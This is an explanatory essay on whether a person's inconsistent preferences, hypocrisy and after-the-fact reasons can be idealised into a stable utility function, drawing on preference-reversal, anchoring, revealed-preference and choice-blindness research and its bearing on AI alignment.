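# Inconsistent preferences, hypocrisy and after-the-fact justification: what they mean for idealising a person's values

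## What it means to extract and idealise a person's values

Idealising a person's values means replacing their current values with those they would have after some specified correction, such as more information or reflection. Some economists judge a policy by what people would choose if they made no errors. Some moral philosophers define a person's good as whatever that person would want if fully informed. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values, use idealised values in proposals for what a powerful AI should aim at. All of them have to start from actual people, who make opposite choices on different days, justify choices with reasons that had little to do with making them, and blame others for what they excuse in themselves. Can any procedure get one stable set of values out of such a person, and would the result still be that person's values?

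### Preference orderings and utility functions

The usual picture of what the result should look like comes from economics, and its basic unit is the preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison, so liking coffee more than tea is a preference, but simply liking coffee is not. A preference ordering ranks a set of options by what a person would rather have.

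An ordering is well behaved if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C.

A utility function gives each option a number, so that a person prefers A to B exactly when u(A) > u(B). The numbers do not stand for amounts of pleasure. *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* points out that people will laugh if asked how many units of happiness a banana would give them, but they can say whether they would prefer a banana to an apple. Completeness and transitivity allow an economist to turn such answers into a numerical measure. For a finite list, each option's number can be the number of options on the list, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If someone ranks tea over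 coffee over water, then tea = 3, coffee = 2 and water = 1. The numbers 100, 7 and 0 would work just as well, because only their order matters.

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function for this person would need u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A). The first two inequalities imply u(A) > u(C), which contradicts the third, so no choice of numbers can represent these preferences. A different problem arises when the person has no view about how some options compare. Any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so a utility function that covers all the options implies a preference or indifference between every pair, even where the person had neither.

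Sensible comparisons can lead to cyclic preferences more easily than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopper comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The shopper prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer, box 2 to box 3 because its green ball is nicer, and box 3 to box 1 because its blue ball is nicer. In each comparison, the shopper notices no other difference.

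The best-known argument that a rational person should avoid cycles is the money pump, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. A stamp collector with the cycle above walks into a shop with stamp A and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. The dealer sells her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she keeps paying regardless of what has already happened, whereas a real collector would presumably stop trading. It also gives her a reason to drop one of her three preferences but no way to choose which, and this limit matters a good deal for idealisation. Dropping any one of them leaves a consistent ranking, but each ranking has a different stamp at the top. Dropping the preference for C over A leaves A > B > C, dropping A over B leaves B > C > A, and dropping B over C leaves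 C > A > B.

An ordering alone is not enough for decisions under risk, because it does not record how much better one option is than another. The standard remedy is to ask about lotteries, a method that an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* traces to Ramsey and to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose someone ranks A over B over C. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. If the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then u(B) = 0.7. Most AI researchers have this richer kind of utility function in mind, and it requires the person's answers to be even more consistent than an ordering does.

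### Why anyone wants such a function

An AI that acts for someone will meet situations that its user never foresaw. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues for looking beyond instructions because a system that works much faster than people cannot wait for them to direct every step and has to decide well by default. A list of the user's past choices is not enough, because it covers only the choices that came up and so rarely includes emergencies, where a good decision may matter most. A utility function, if one exists, ranks every outcome that anyone can describe, including those nobody has seen yet.

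*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a dominant "preferentist" approach that treats human values as preferences and preferences as a utility or reward function. Much of this approach relies on revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what someone chooses rather than what they say. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds the same assumption behind the training of current language models, where developers collect people's comparisons of answers and use these as a proxy for values.

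Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute that the target has to be a utility function. They argue that rational agents need not have globally consistent preferences, and that when someone's preferences change or conflict across contexts, it is unclear what aligning an AI with those preferences means. They would have an assistant follow the standards that people agree a good assistant should meet. If they are right, an AI could do without a complete ordering of its user's values. But it would still have to do something when the user wants one thing today and another tomorrow, and a good assistant presumably needs some view of which to serve.

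### Three ways to idealise

Even when a person's raw choices are consistent, they are a poor guide to what the person values. People choose out of ignorance or addiction, or because they have had hard lives and learned to expect little. Proposals to correct what people want before acting on it try to address this problem, and they take three main forms.

Removing mistakes means setting aside the choices in which a person misjudged the facts or slipped, and inferring their preferences from their other choices. Combining conflicting preferences means taking each competing want at face value, weighting it, and merging them all into one ordering. Asking what a better-informed self would want means imagining what the person would want after more learning and thought, and going by those wishes.

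Actual proposals often mix these approaches. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) covers the alignment researcher's plan, which is mainly of the combining kind. An AI does most of the inferring of what a person prefers, while people supply the assumptions and the procedure for merging the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) applies the idea of the better-informed self to humanity as a whole.

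Each form of idealisation needs a standard that comes from outside the person's choices. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) compares this standard to a corrective lens or filter over the preferences an observer can see, and concedes that whoever applies one is no longer only reporting observations. Someone has to decide what counts as a mistake, how much weight each want gets, or what kind of reflection deserves trust. The corrected preferences may still be cruel or self-destructive, because on the view the paper takes from David Hume, a person can be fully informed and reason flawlessly about means and still have such ends.

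### Anna

Suppose Anna has a spare $50 each month. She gives it to charity if she decides on a calm evening, and spends it on dinner if she decides on a stressful one. When asked, she says that giving matters more. She calls a colleague selfish when he spends his own spare $50 on dinner, but explains her own dinners as rest she had earned.

Anna seems to prefer giving to dinner and also dinner to giving. No utility function over those two options can fit both preferences, for the same reason that none fits the cycle. One might reply that she faces four options, because giving and dinner each count as a different option after a calm day than after a stressful one. A function that ranks giving first on calm days and dinner first on stressful days fits everything she does.

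Sometimes such a reply is clearly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a guest, Erna, who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but takes one when there is also an orange. Her choices are consistent because she is being polite, and taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking an apple when other fruit remains. But an observer who can split options as finely as they like can make any behaviour consistent, including the stamp collector's (she likes A-when-the-alternative-is-B, and so on). The resulting function will be useless in new situations, which is where it was needed. So a finer description needs more support than the fact that it fits the behaviour. Anna's talk of earned rest supports the distinction between calm and stressful days, but her verdict on her colleague counts against it, unless she first asked what sort of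 day he had had.

### Three readings of an inconsistency

If the finer description does not settle the matter, a person's inconsistent choices have three possible explanations: the person has a preference and fails to act on it, the preference has changed, or the person never had a settled preference.

The first possibility is that Anna prefers giving but fails to act on that preference because stress wears her down, and she finds an excuse afterwards. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, with short-term wants for comfort or relief alongside longer-term commitments about what sort of person to be, and these layers can conflict. Anna's dinners would then belong to the short-term layer and her principles to the longer-term one.

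Alignment researchers often model people's failures to act on their preferences as random noise. In the most common version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability that someone picks an option is proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose that in one year Anna gives seven times and dines out five times. Under this model, the utility of giving exceeds that of dining out by ln(7/5)/β, or about 0.34/β, and the five dinners are random errors, although all five fell on stressful evenings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that people depart from their preferences in systematic ways, which noise cannot represent.

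Anna might instead prefer dinner, and fail to act on that preference on calm evenings, when she gives her money away because she likes to think of herself as generous. Her bank statements would look exactly the same. Saying that she fails to act on a preference therefore does not establish which preference she has, and whether behaviour alone could ever settle this is a separate, hard problem.

Alternatively, Anna's preference may change with the day, without anything having failed. She prefers giving on calm evenings and dinner on stressful ones, and each preference is real while it lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects evidence of such changes, including links between blood sugar and eating, and between age and many habits. It also describes someone who would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow, yet would rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. If that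 pattern holds, the person will want to switch to the single apple when day 50 arrives. Anna could likewise sincerely plan on the first of the month to give, then sincerely want dinner when the evening comes.

Philosophers disagree about whether a change of this sort is itself a defect. John Rawls held that rationality requires equal concern for all parts of one's life, so a pleasure shouldn't count for more just because it is near. Derek Parfit questioned whether there is one enduring self whose interests could be added up this way. If a person is more like a series of overlapping selves, it is not obvious that the Anna who plans has any authority over the Anna who is tired.

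The remaining possibility is that Anna has no standing preference between charity and dinner, and forms one each time the question arises. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) starts from the view that people in new contexts rarely have existing preferences to extract, and instead form them by reflecting. Its system uses a language model to guide users through that reflection.

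How much such reflection could achieve depends on what kind of gap Anna has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that a person can close in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all. An hour of honest thought might always lead Anna to the same answer, and it would then be fair to say that she discovered what she preferred. Or it might lead her to charity if she begins by thinking about poverty and to dinner if she begins by thinking about her health. Or she might find that a stranger's need and her own exhaustion have no common measure, and still be undecided after an hour. Idealisation recovers something that was already there only in the first case.

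### Why the readings call for different corrections

Suppose Anna hands her monthly $50 to an AI assistant and asks it to do what she really wants. If she still prefers to donate when stressed but fails to do it, the assistant should send the money to charity on stressful evenings too, and she might thank it for that. If stress changes her preference, the same policy overrides what she truly wants that evening in favour of what she wants when calmer. The assistant would do better to follow her preference that evening, or to split the money by a rule she could accept both when calm and when stressed. If she has no settled preference, the assistant can help her form one, but it will then influence the outcome. Kanwal and Tran emphasise that even asking people for their preferences is an intervention, since the wording and order of questions affect their answers.

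A procedure can also settle the case in advance without anyone noticing. In an influential definition by the philosopher Richard Arneson, a person's ideal preferences are those they would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. For Anna, the result depends almost entirely on the calm mood, because she gives when she is calm. The definition gets her right if her stress is a distortion, but if a stressful day gives her a real reason to rest, it removes that reason along with the stress.

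Her record of choices doesn't show which of these is true, so the evidence has to come from psychology. If Anna said while ordering dinner that she wished she were giving the money away, that would point towards a failure to act. An answer that stayed the same however the question was phrased, and changed only with her stress, would suggest a change of preference. If rewording the question flipped her answer within a single evening, she probably had no settled preference to report. These signs are far from conclusive, partly because they rely on what Anna says about herself, and she may have thought of her story about earned rest only after she had booked the table.

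## How inconsistent people's choices are

One way to test whether someone has a settled preference is to ask for it in two different forms. In utility theory, a person who prefers A to B should also put a higher price on A, because both answers come from the same underlying values. Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that the two answers often conflict, and in a predictable direction.

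### Preference reversals

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave people pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value (the average payoff over many plays). In one pair, the safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95. The long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

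In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and gave the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot. Only 29 ever chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet. The stakes were imaginary, but in a smaller experiment 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They gave every answer three times and heard their earlier answers before giving the final one. Six of them still put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes.

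Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. When people price an attractive bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, and for a long shot they don't adjust far enough. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. People chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when the safe bet did. The difference in losses had no such effect on prices. A bigger prize on the long shot made people more likely to price it above the safe bet, but no more likely to choose it.

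The experimenters then tried to talk 11 of the roulette players out of their reversals. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, had chosen the safe bet all three times, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and finally 550. A dealer could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer, and the dealer could repeat the trades. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about this money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers were how they really felt. As with the stamp collector, the argument doesn't show which answer to change.

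In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that preference reversals came from flaws in the psychologists' methods, such as weak incentives or people haggling when asked for a selling price. They varied the design to rule out these explanations, but the reversals persisted, as Collins and James (2015) note. Grether and Plott also reported that paying people made reversals more common, although this depends on how reversals are counted.

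### Random error or an effect of the question

People also make slips, and two unreliable answers will sometimes disagree even if the person has a perfectly stable preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether slips alone could explain their results. Their model gives each person one true preference, which the person sometimes misreports. Let p be the probability that someone truly prefers the safe bet, r the error rate in choosing and s the error rate in pricing. The probability that someone chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher is then

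p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s).

The first term covers people who truly prefer the safe bet and slip in pricing, and the second covers people who truly prefer the long shot and slip in choosing. Similar formulas give the other three combinations. The first experiment produced these shares:

| | Higher price on the safe bet | Higher price on the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
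| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

No values of p, r and s fit this table. Solving the equations gives p(1 − p) = 0.295, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, which it reaches at p = 0.5. If p is 0.5, the model predicts equally many reversals in each direction, whatever the error rates, but the actual figures were 42.5% and 3.1%.

The students' ratings of their own preferences are evidence that they did not choose almost at random. On a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), the average strength was 2.94, and 65% of the students never called a preference slight. Preferences that people later reversed were about as strong as the ones they kept. These ratings make it harder to defend the error account by dropping p = 0.5 and saying that nearly everyone truly prefers the long shot, as the prices suggest. The choices split 51 to 49, so if nearly everyone did prefer the long shot, people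 must have chosen almost at random.

The same test works outside the casino. One could measure the noise in Anna's answers by asking her the same question, in the same words, on several calm evenings. Then one could change the form of the question, for example by asking how much she would pay for a dinner and how much she would pay to make a donation. If her answers to the two forms disagree no more than one would expect from her repeated answers to one form, noise is enough to explain the disagreement. If she answers each form consistently but the two answers differ, the form itself is affecting what she says. Both can happen at once. Collins and James argue that preference reversals require both an effect of the response mode and some randomness in choice.

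### Measuring inconsistency across many purchases

Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to produce reversals, so their figures don't measure how inconsistent people are in general. To measure that, economists test series of purchases against the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A person who buys basket X when they could have afforded basket Y reveals that they like X at least as much as Y. If someone's purchases reveal this ranking, directly or through a chain of other baskets, the axiom requires that they never buy Y at prices where X would have cost less.

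Suppose Anna splits $50 a month between cheap dinners out and meals for a shelter. In January a dinner costs $10 and a shelter meal $5, and she buys four dinners and two shelter meals. In February the prices swap, and she buys two dinners and four shelter meals. She spends the full $50 each month, but the other month's basket would have cost her only $40. So she turned down each basket once when she could have bought it and had $10 left over. Assuming she would always rather have more than less, no utility function can fit both choices, because it would have to rank each basket above the other.

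The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function fits all of them. He later proposed an index of how far a person's purchases fall short of GARP. He reduced each budget to a fraction e of its size and counted X as revealed preferred to Y only if the person could have bought Y with the reduced budget. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. With 80% of her money, Anna has $40, which is exactly what the other basket costs, so her purchases are compatible with indifference between the two. With any more, the contradiction returns, so her index is 0.8. If one of the rejected baskets had cost $45, the index would have been 0.9, because undoing one of the two comparisons is enough to remove the contradiction.

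Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured this index in 1,182 Dutch adults from a panel designed to represent the country's Dutch-speaking population. Each person made 25 choices, dividing points between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed each time. Only one account, chosen at random with equal odds, would pay out. The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove the contradictions. In an earlier laboratory study, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 choices each, which is a stricter test. In the Dutch sample, older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes.

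Most people are neither perfectly consistent nor close to chaotic, at least with a simple task and a clear display. But a high consistency score is weaker evidence of good choices than it seems, because someone who puts every point into the same account every time scores a perfect 1, even though this often means buying the more expensive account when both are equally likely to pay. To detect this behaviour, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, and recalculated the scores, which lowered the average to 0.733.

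A low score can also have more than one explanation. Choi and colleagues list three possible causes: mouse or arithmetic errors, simple rules that people adopt because the best choice is hard to work out, and preferences that depend on something the observer doesn't record. If that unrecorded factor changes between choices, as mood might, a person can violate GARP while doing exactly what they want each time. Anna's index measures how inconsistent her choices are, but not which of these causes is responsible.

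Some evidence suggests that part of the inconsistency is error. Choi and colleagues found that households had 15–19% more wealth when the person who handled their finances scored one standard deviation higher on the consistency index, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. They take this to mean that the index measures a general ability to make decisions, though something they did not measure could explain the correlation. If they are right, some inconsistencies are mistakes that people would be glad to be rid of, and they would benefit from a procedure that removed those.

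### Orderly choices from arbitrary starting points

People can also rank products consistently even when an irrelevant number, called an anchor, affects how much they would pay for them. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But over 95% of all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

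Because the students may not have known what a keyboard was worth, Ariely and colleagues had other people listen to an unpleasant noise and name the payment they would need to hear it again. People who first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise would last longer. In another experiment, people who began by pricing 600 seconds of noise wanted $5.16 for it, while those who had already priced two shorter noises wanted $7.15, because they had set a price for the short noise and scaled up from there.

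Ariely and colleagues conclude that people's first valuation is partly arbitrary and that they then keep later ones in line with it. Someone who remembered all their past choices could keep new ones transitive with them, even if they started with no preferences. On this account, a person could score a perfect 1 on Afriat's index without having had any values before the first question.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, repeated part of this work and urged caution about striking first results in general. Before their paper appeared in print, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), three psychologists who blog as Data Colada, argued in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that its results were entirely consistent with the original ones, and that Maniadis, Tufano and List had misread them as a failure to replicate. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring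 in Economics*, later pooled 53 studies of what people would pay or accept. They found a moderate anchoring effect, smaller than in the early studies, and no sign that financial incentives changed it.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers 2,601 effect sizes from all kinds of numerical judgements. High anchors led to answers about 0.8 standard deviations higher than low anchors did, and the effect remained large after correcting for unpublished studies. But it shrank or vanished when the anchor was a random number, and shrank when people had incentives to be accurate.

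Anchoring is real, but the effect is probably smaller than the social security result suggests. This matters because random anchors are the best evidence that people's valuations are arbitrary. Someone who offers more for a keyboard after seeing a plausible price may just have learned something about what keyboards cost, and a person with stable preferences would also offer more.

In one of the noise experiments, people's anchors changed the payment they asked for but not where they placed the noise in a list of annoyances such as missing a bus. But anchors can still affect rankings that include money, because a price compares a good with money. A student who would pay $56 for the keyboard prefers it to $40, while one who would pay only $16 prefers the $40. A procedure that needs only an ordering therefore can't ignore anchoring if the ordering includes money or anything else people must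 give up.

### Constructed or discovered preferences

Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences as they answer a question, using whatever method it suggests. If so, we should expect reversals, because pricing and choosing suggest different methods. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec go further in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, reporting some studies in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample.

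Plott instead proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have stable preferences but don't yet know how to act on them in an unfamiliar setting. He argued that they find out what they want through practice, feedback and real consequences, and that their inconsistencies then fade. An early laboratory answer would therefore be a poor measurement of a real preference. A simpler version of the stable-preference view leaves out the learning and treats the inconsistencies as random error, but the reversal data don't support random error as the whole explanation.

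Experience makes preference reversals less frequent. Grether and Cox (1996) found this in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, in tests with incentives, repetition and feedback, both in markets and outside them. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went in each direction about equally often, as we would expect from random error.

Plott's claim requires more than fading inconsistency. If people are discovering a preference that already exists, they should reach the same answer wherever they start. Ariely and colleagues tested this by having people give prices over nine rounds, and the prices from the high-anchor and low-anchor groups did not move closer together. They then had people bid against each other in groups of six to eight, with everyone in a group given the same anchor. Bids within each group converged, but on a level that depended on the group's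 anchor. Someone who saw only one of these markets would have taken its settled price for a discovered preference.

Plott's defenders can fairly reply that nine rounds is not much practice, and that setting a price for listening to a noise is an unusual task. According to Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, most researchers take the middle position that people construct preferences when a choice is new to them. That seems sensible, but it leaves a problem for idealisation. Anna has eaten plenty of dinners, and a few years of monthly decisions might teach her what she wants to do with $50. Nobody gets that kind of practice at choosing a career or having a first child, and these are choices where people would most like to know what they really value.

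### Stability over months and years

If people have lasting preferences, their answers should also stay much the same over longer periods. In a two-year field study, Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger offered people a choice between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. They reported in 2015 that the average pattern of choices had not changed. Individuals' answers were also fairly stable by the standards of such research, but some people's shifted, and the shifts were unrelated to changes in their circumstances. For attitudes to risk, stability depends on the measure. Renato Frey and colleagues found in 2017 that answers to questionnaires were considerably more stable over six months than behaviour in gambling tasks.

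A low correlation between two tests can mean that the preference changed or that the test was noisy. A high correlation is easier to misread, because a retest normally repeats the question in the same form and so misses inconsistencies between forms. The student who chose the safe bet all three times and priced the long shot higher all three times would have looked consistent on a retest of either question, even though the choices conflict with the prices.

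## Reasons invented after a choice

People often explain a choice, usually in good faith, with a reason that played no part in causing it. Psychologists call this post-hoc justification, or confabulation. Asking someone for their reasons when their choices conflict therefore may not reveal why they chose as they did. Anna says she had earned a rest, which would explain why she chooses differently on stressful evenings, but that may not be what caused her choice.

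Experiments on reasons invented after a choice have prompted three claims of very different strength: that people misreport what caused their choice, that they lose track of which option they chose, and that they had no preference in the first place. Only the third would leave idealisation with no preference to recover.

### The identical stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied it when asked whether position could have played a part.

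Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. On their account, people answer a "why" question by working out what would plausibly lead someone to choose that way. The answer is right when the real cause is obvious. Quality is a plausible reason for choosing stockings and position isn't, so people cite quality.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer (in this case, the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide. When asked directly, about a third accepted that the pairs had influenced them. Their answers to that question also look like guesswork,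 because for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more people reported one than the pairs had probably affected.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. Critics soon added that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one study found clear signs that people had some access to their own thinking.

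*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that many readers of the stockings study confuse the process of deciding with its causes. Suppose a shopper looks from left to right, and the last pair strikes her as the softest. If she says she chose it because it felt softest, she may be reporting her decision accurately. She doesn't know that it felt softest because she examined it last. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it is less help to someone trying to learn her values from what she says. They could correctly infer that she likes soft stockings, but would be wrong to think that she prefers this pair to the others.

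### Swapped faces, jams and moral opinions

The stockings study shows a pattern across a group. Some people who picked the right-most pair would have picked it wherever it lay, so nobody can say which individuals gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem by using a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*.

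Researchers showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid across the card hidden behind the chosen one. The participant then picked up the face they had rejected and explained why they had chosen it. Two people saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, and the other 118 produced 354 swapped trials.

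People noticed only 46 of these swaps (13%) at the time, counting any sign that they thought something was wrong. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed pick out the swapped photographs. Adding these later claims brought the total to at most 26%, even counting those from people who also picked out photographs that were never swapped. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to choose, and they noticed slightly more swaps when time was unlimited. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

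Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Independent raters, who did not know which trials were swapped, also compared the reasons people gave. They found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between reasons for swapped and unswapped choices, and the reasons were about equally long. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but still in only 5% of cases. Some reasons given after a swap could apply only to the face in the person's hand, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman was handed a photograph of a dark-haired one and praised her dark hair. Others could apply only to the original choice, as when someone praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a different woman who looked solemn. Many were too general to match to either face.

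The results show that a fluent, detailed and confident reason may still be an invented one. They don't establish that people make up their reasons for ordinary choices too, a possibility that Johansson and colleagues raise as a radical reading. A person who remembers why they chose a face and a person who invents a reason on the spot will both say something brief and pleasant about the face they are holding, so raters could easily fail to tell them apart.

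In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues tried the trick in a Swedish supermarket, where 180 shoppers tasted pairs of jams and smelled pairs of teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different product in each half. The researchers turned the jars over after the first sampling, so shoppers who went back to their favourite got the other product. They counted a swap as detected even if the shopper only remarked that the product seemed stronger or sweeter than before. Shoppers still missed more than half of the swaps between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Those promised their chosen product as a gift were no more likely to notice a swap, and with tea they detected 20% of swaps, against 46% for the rest.

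The method also works on opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some rated general principles, and others rated current Swedish controversies. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed. 69% accepted at least one reversal, and people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

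The table gives the share of swaps that people detected in these experiments.

| Material | Noticed at once | Detected by any measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 13% | at most 26% |
| Jam | 14% | 33% |
| Tea | 14% | 32% |
| Moral principles | 34% | 44% |
| Current moral issues | 49% | 50% |

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), who work outside the Swedish group, say in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated the basic result in a variety of domains. Researchers disagree about why people raise no objection.

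### Noticing without saying so

People may notice a swap and keep quiet because they don't want to accuse the experimenter, or because they think it is part of the task. Psychologists call such pressures demand effects. Hall and colleagues reply that in the supermarket study they explained the trick before asking shoppers whether they had noticed it, so any pressure at that point would have encouraged shoppers to say yes. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* provides some evidence for this. In one experiment, 23% of participants said after such an explanation that they had noticed a changed answer, but 65% of those could not say which one it was.

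Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by having 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer. In eight of 30 trials, the computer later showed the photograph they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. People objected at once to 56% of these swaps. Afterwards, looking at a sheet of all the pairs, they picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass, with few false alarms. Of the ten people who had never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had just given reasons for the picture on the screen.

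With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment, another 23 people picked out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. But their memory for faces was poor. They picked out only 53% of the swaps they had objected to at the time, and wrongly picked about 9% of the unswapped pairs. Suppose that memory and guessing worked the same way for the swaps they let pass, and let x be the share of these that they had noticed. Then

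0.53x + 0.09(1 − x) = 0.29,

which gives x ≈ 0.45. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it suggests that people had noticed nearly half of these swaps and missed the rest.

Their pupils also widened, a common sign of surprise, at swaps they did not mention. With faces, this happened even for swaps that people neither mentioned nor identified later. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, or their brains may have registered a mismatch they were never aware of.

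These figures don't carry over directly to the card trick. A computer user can suppose that they pressed the wrong key, and eight swaps are easier to notice than three. Someone holding the card they apparently just chose has much better evidence that it is the right one, and Grassi and colleagues point out that trusting it over a faint memory may be reasonable. When people don't mention a swap on a computer, it is probably often because they noticed it and played along. This explains a smaller, unknown share of the cases with cards. Reasons that people make up to be polite are still made up, so they are unreliable.

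### Choices between nearly equal options

People also have little reason to remember a choice that was almost a tie, and Johansson and colleagues had roughly matched the faces in each pair for attractiveness. They report that people were no better at noticing swaps between faces that looked less alike, but this doesn't rule out near-ties, because two faces can look different and still be equally attractive. In the face experiment by Grassi and colleagues, people objected less often when the two faces had similar attractiveness ratings, and more often when they felt sure of their choice. Grassi and colleagues also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands detected about 85% of swaps.

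The moral survey is harder to explain this way. People with stronger opinions caught more reversals, but participants still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. The experimenter restated each reversed position aloud, so misreading probably doesn't explain this. Still, someone who rates a statement 9 in a park survey may not hold a deep conviction. The statement might only have sounded right to them, and its opposite might sound right too if someone presented it as their own view.

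### Moral judgement and moral dumbfounding

The readiness to argue for a reversed opinion fits a theory the psychologist Jonathan Haidt published in 2001. He argued that people usually make moral judgements by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards, mostly to persuade others. He compared moral reasoning to a lawyer defending a client. He accepted that people sometimes reason their way to a new view, and that other people's arguments can change their intuitions, but thought private reflection rarely overturns a first reaction.

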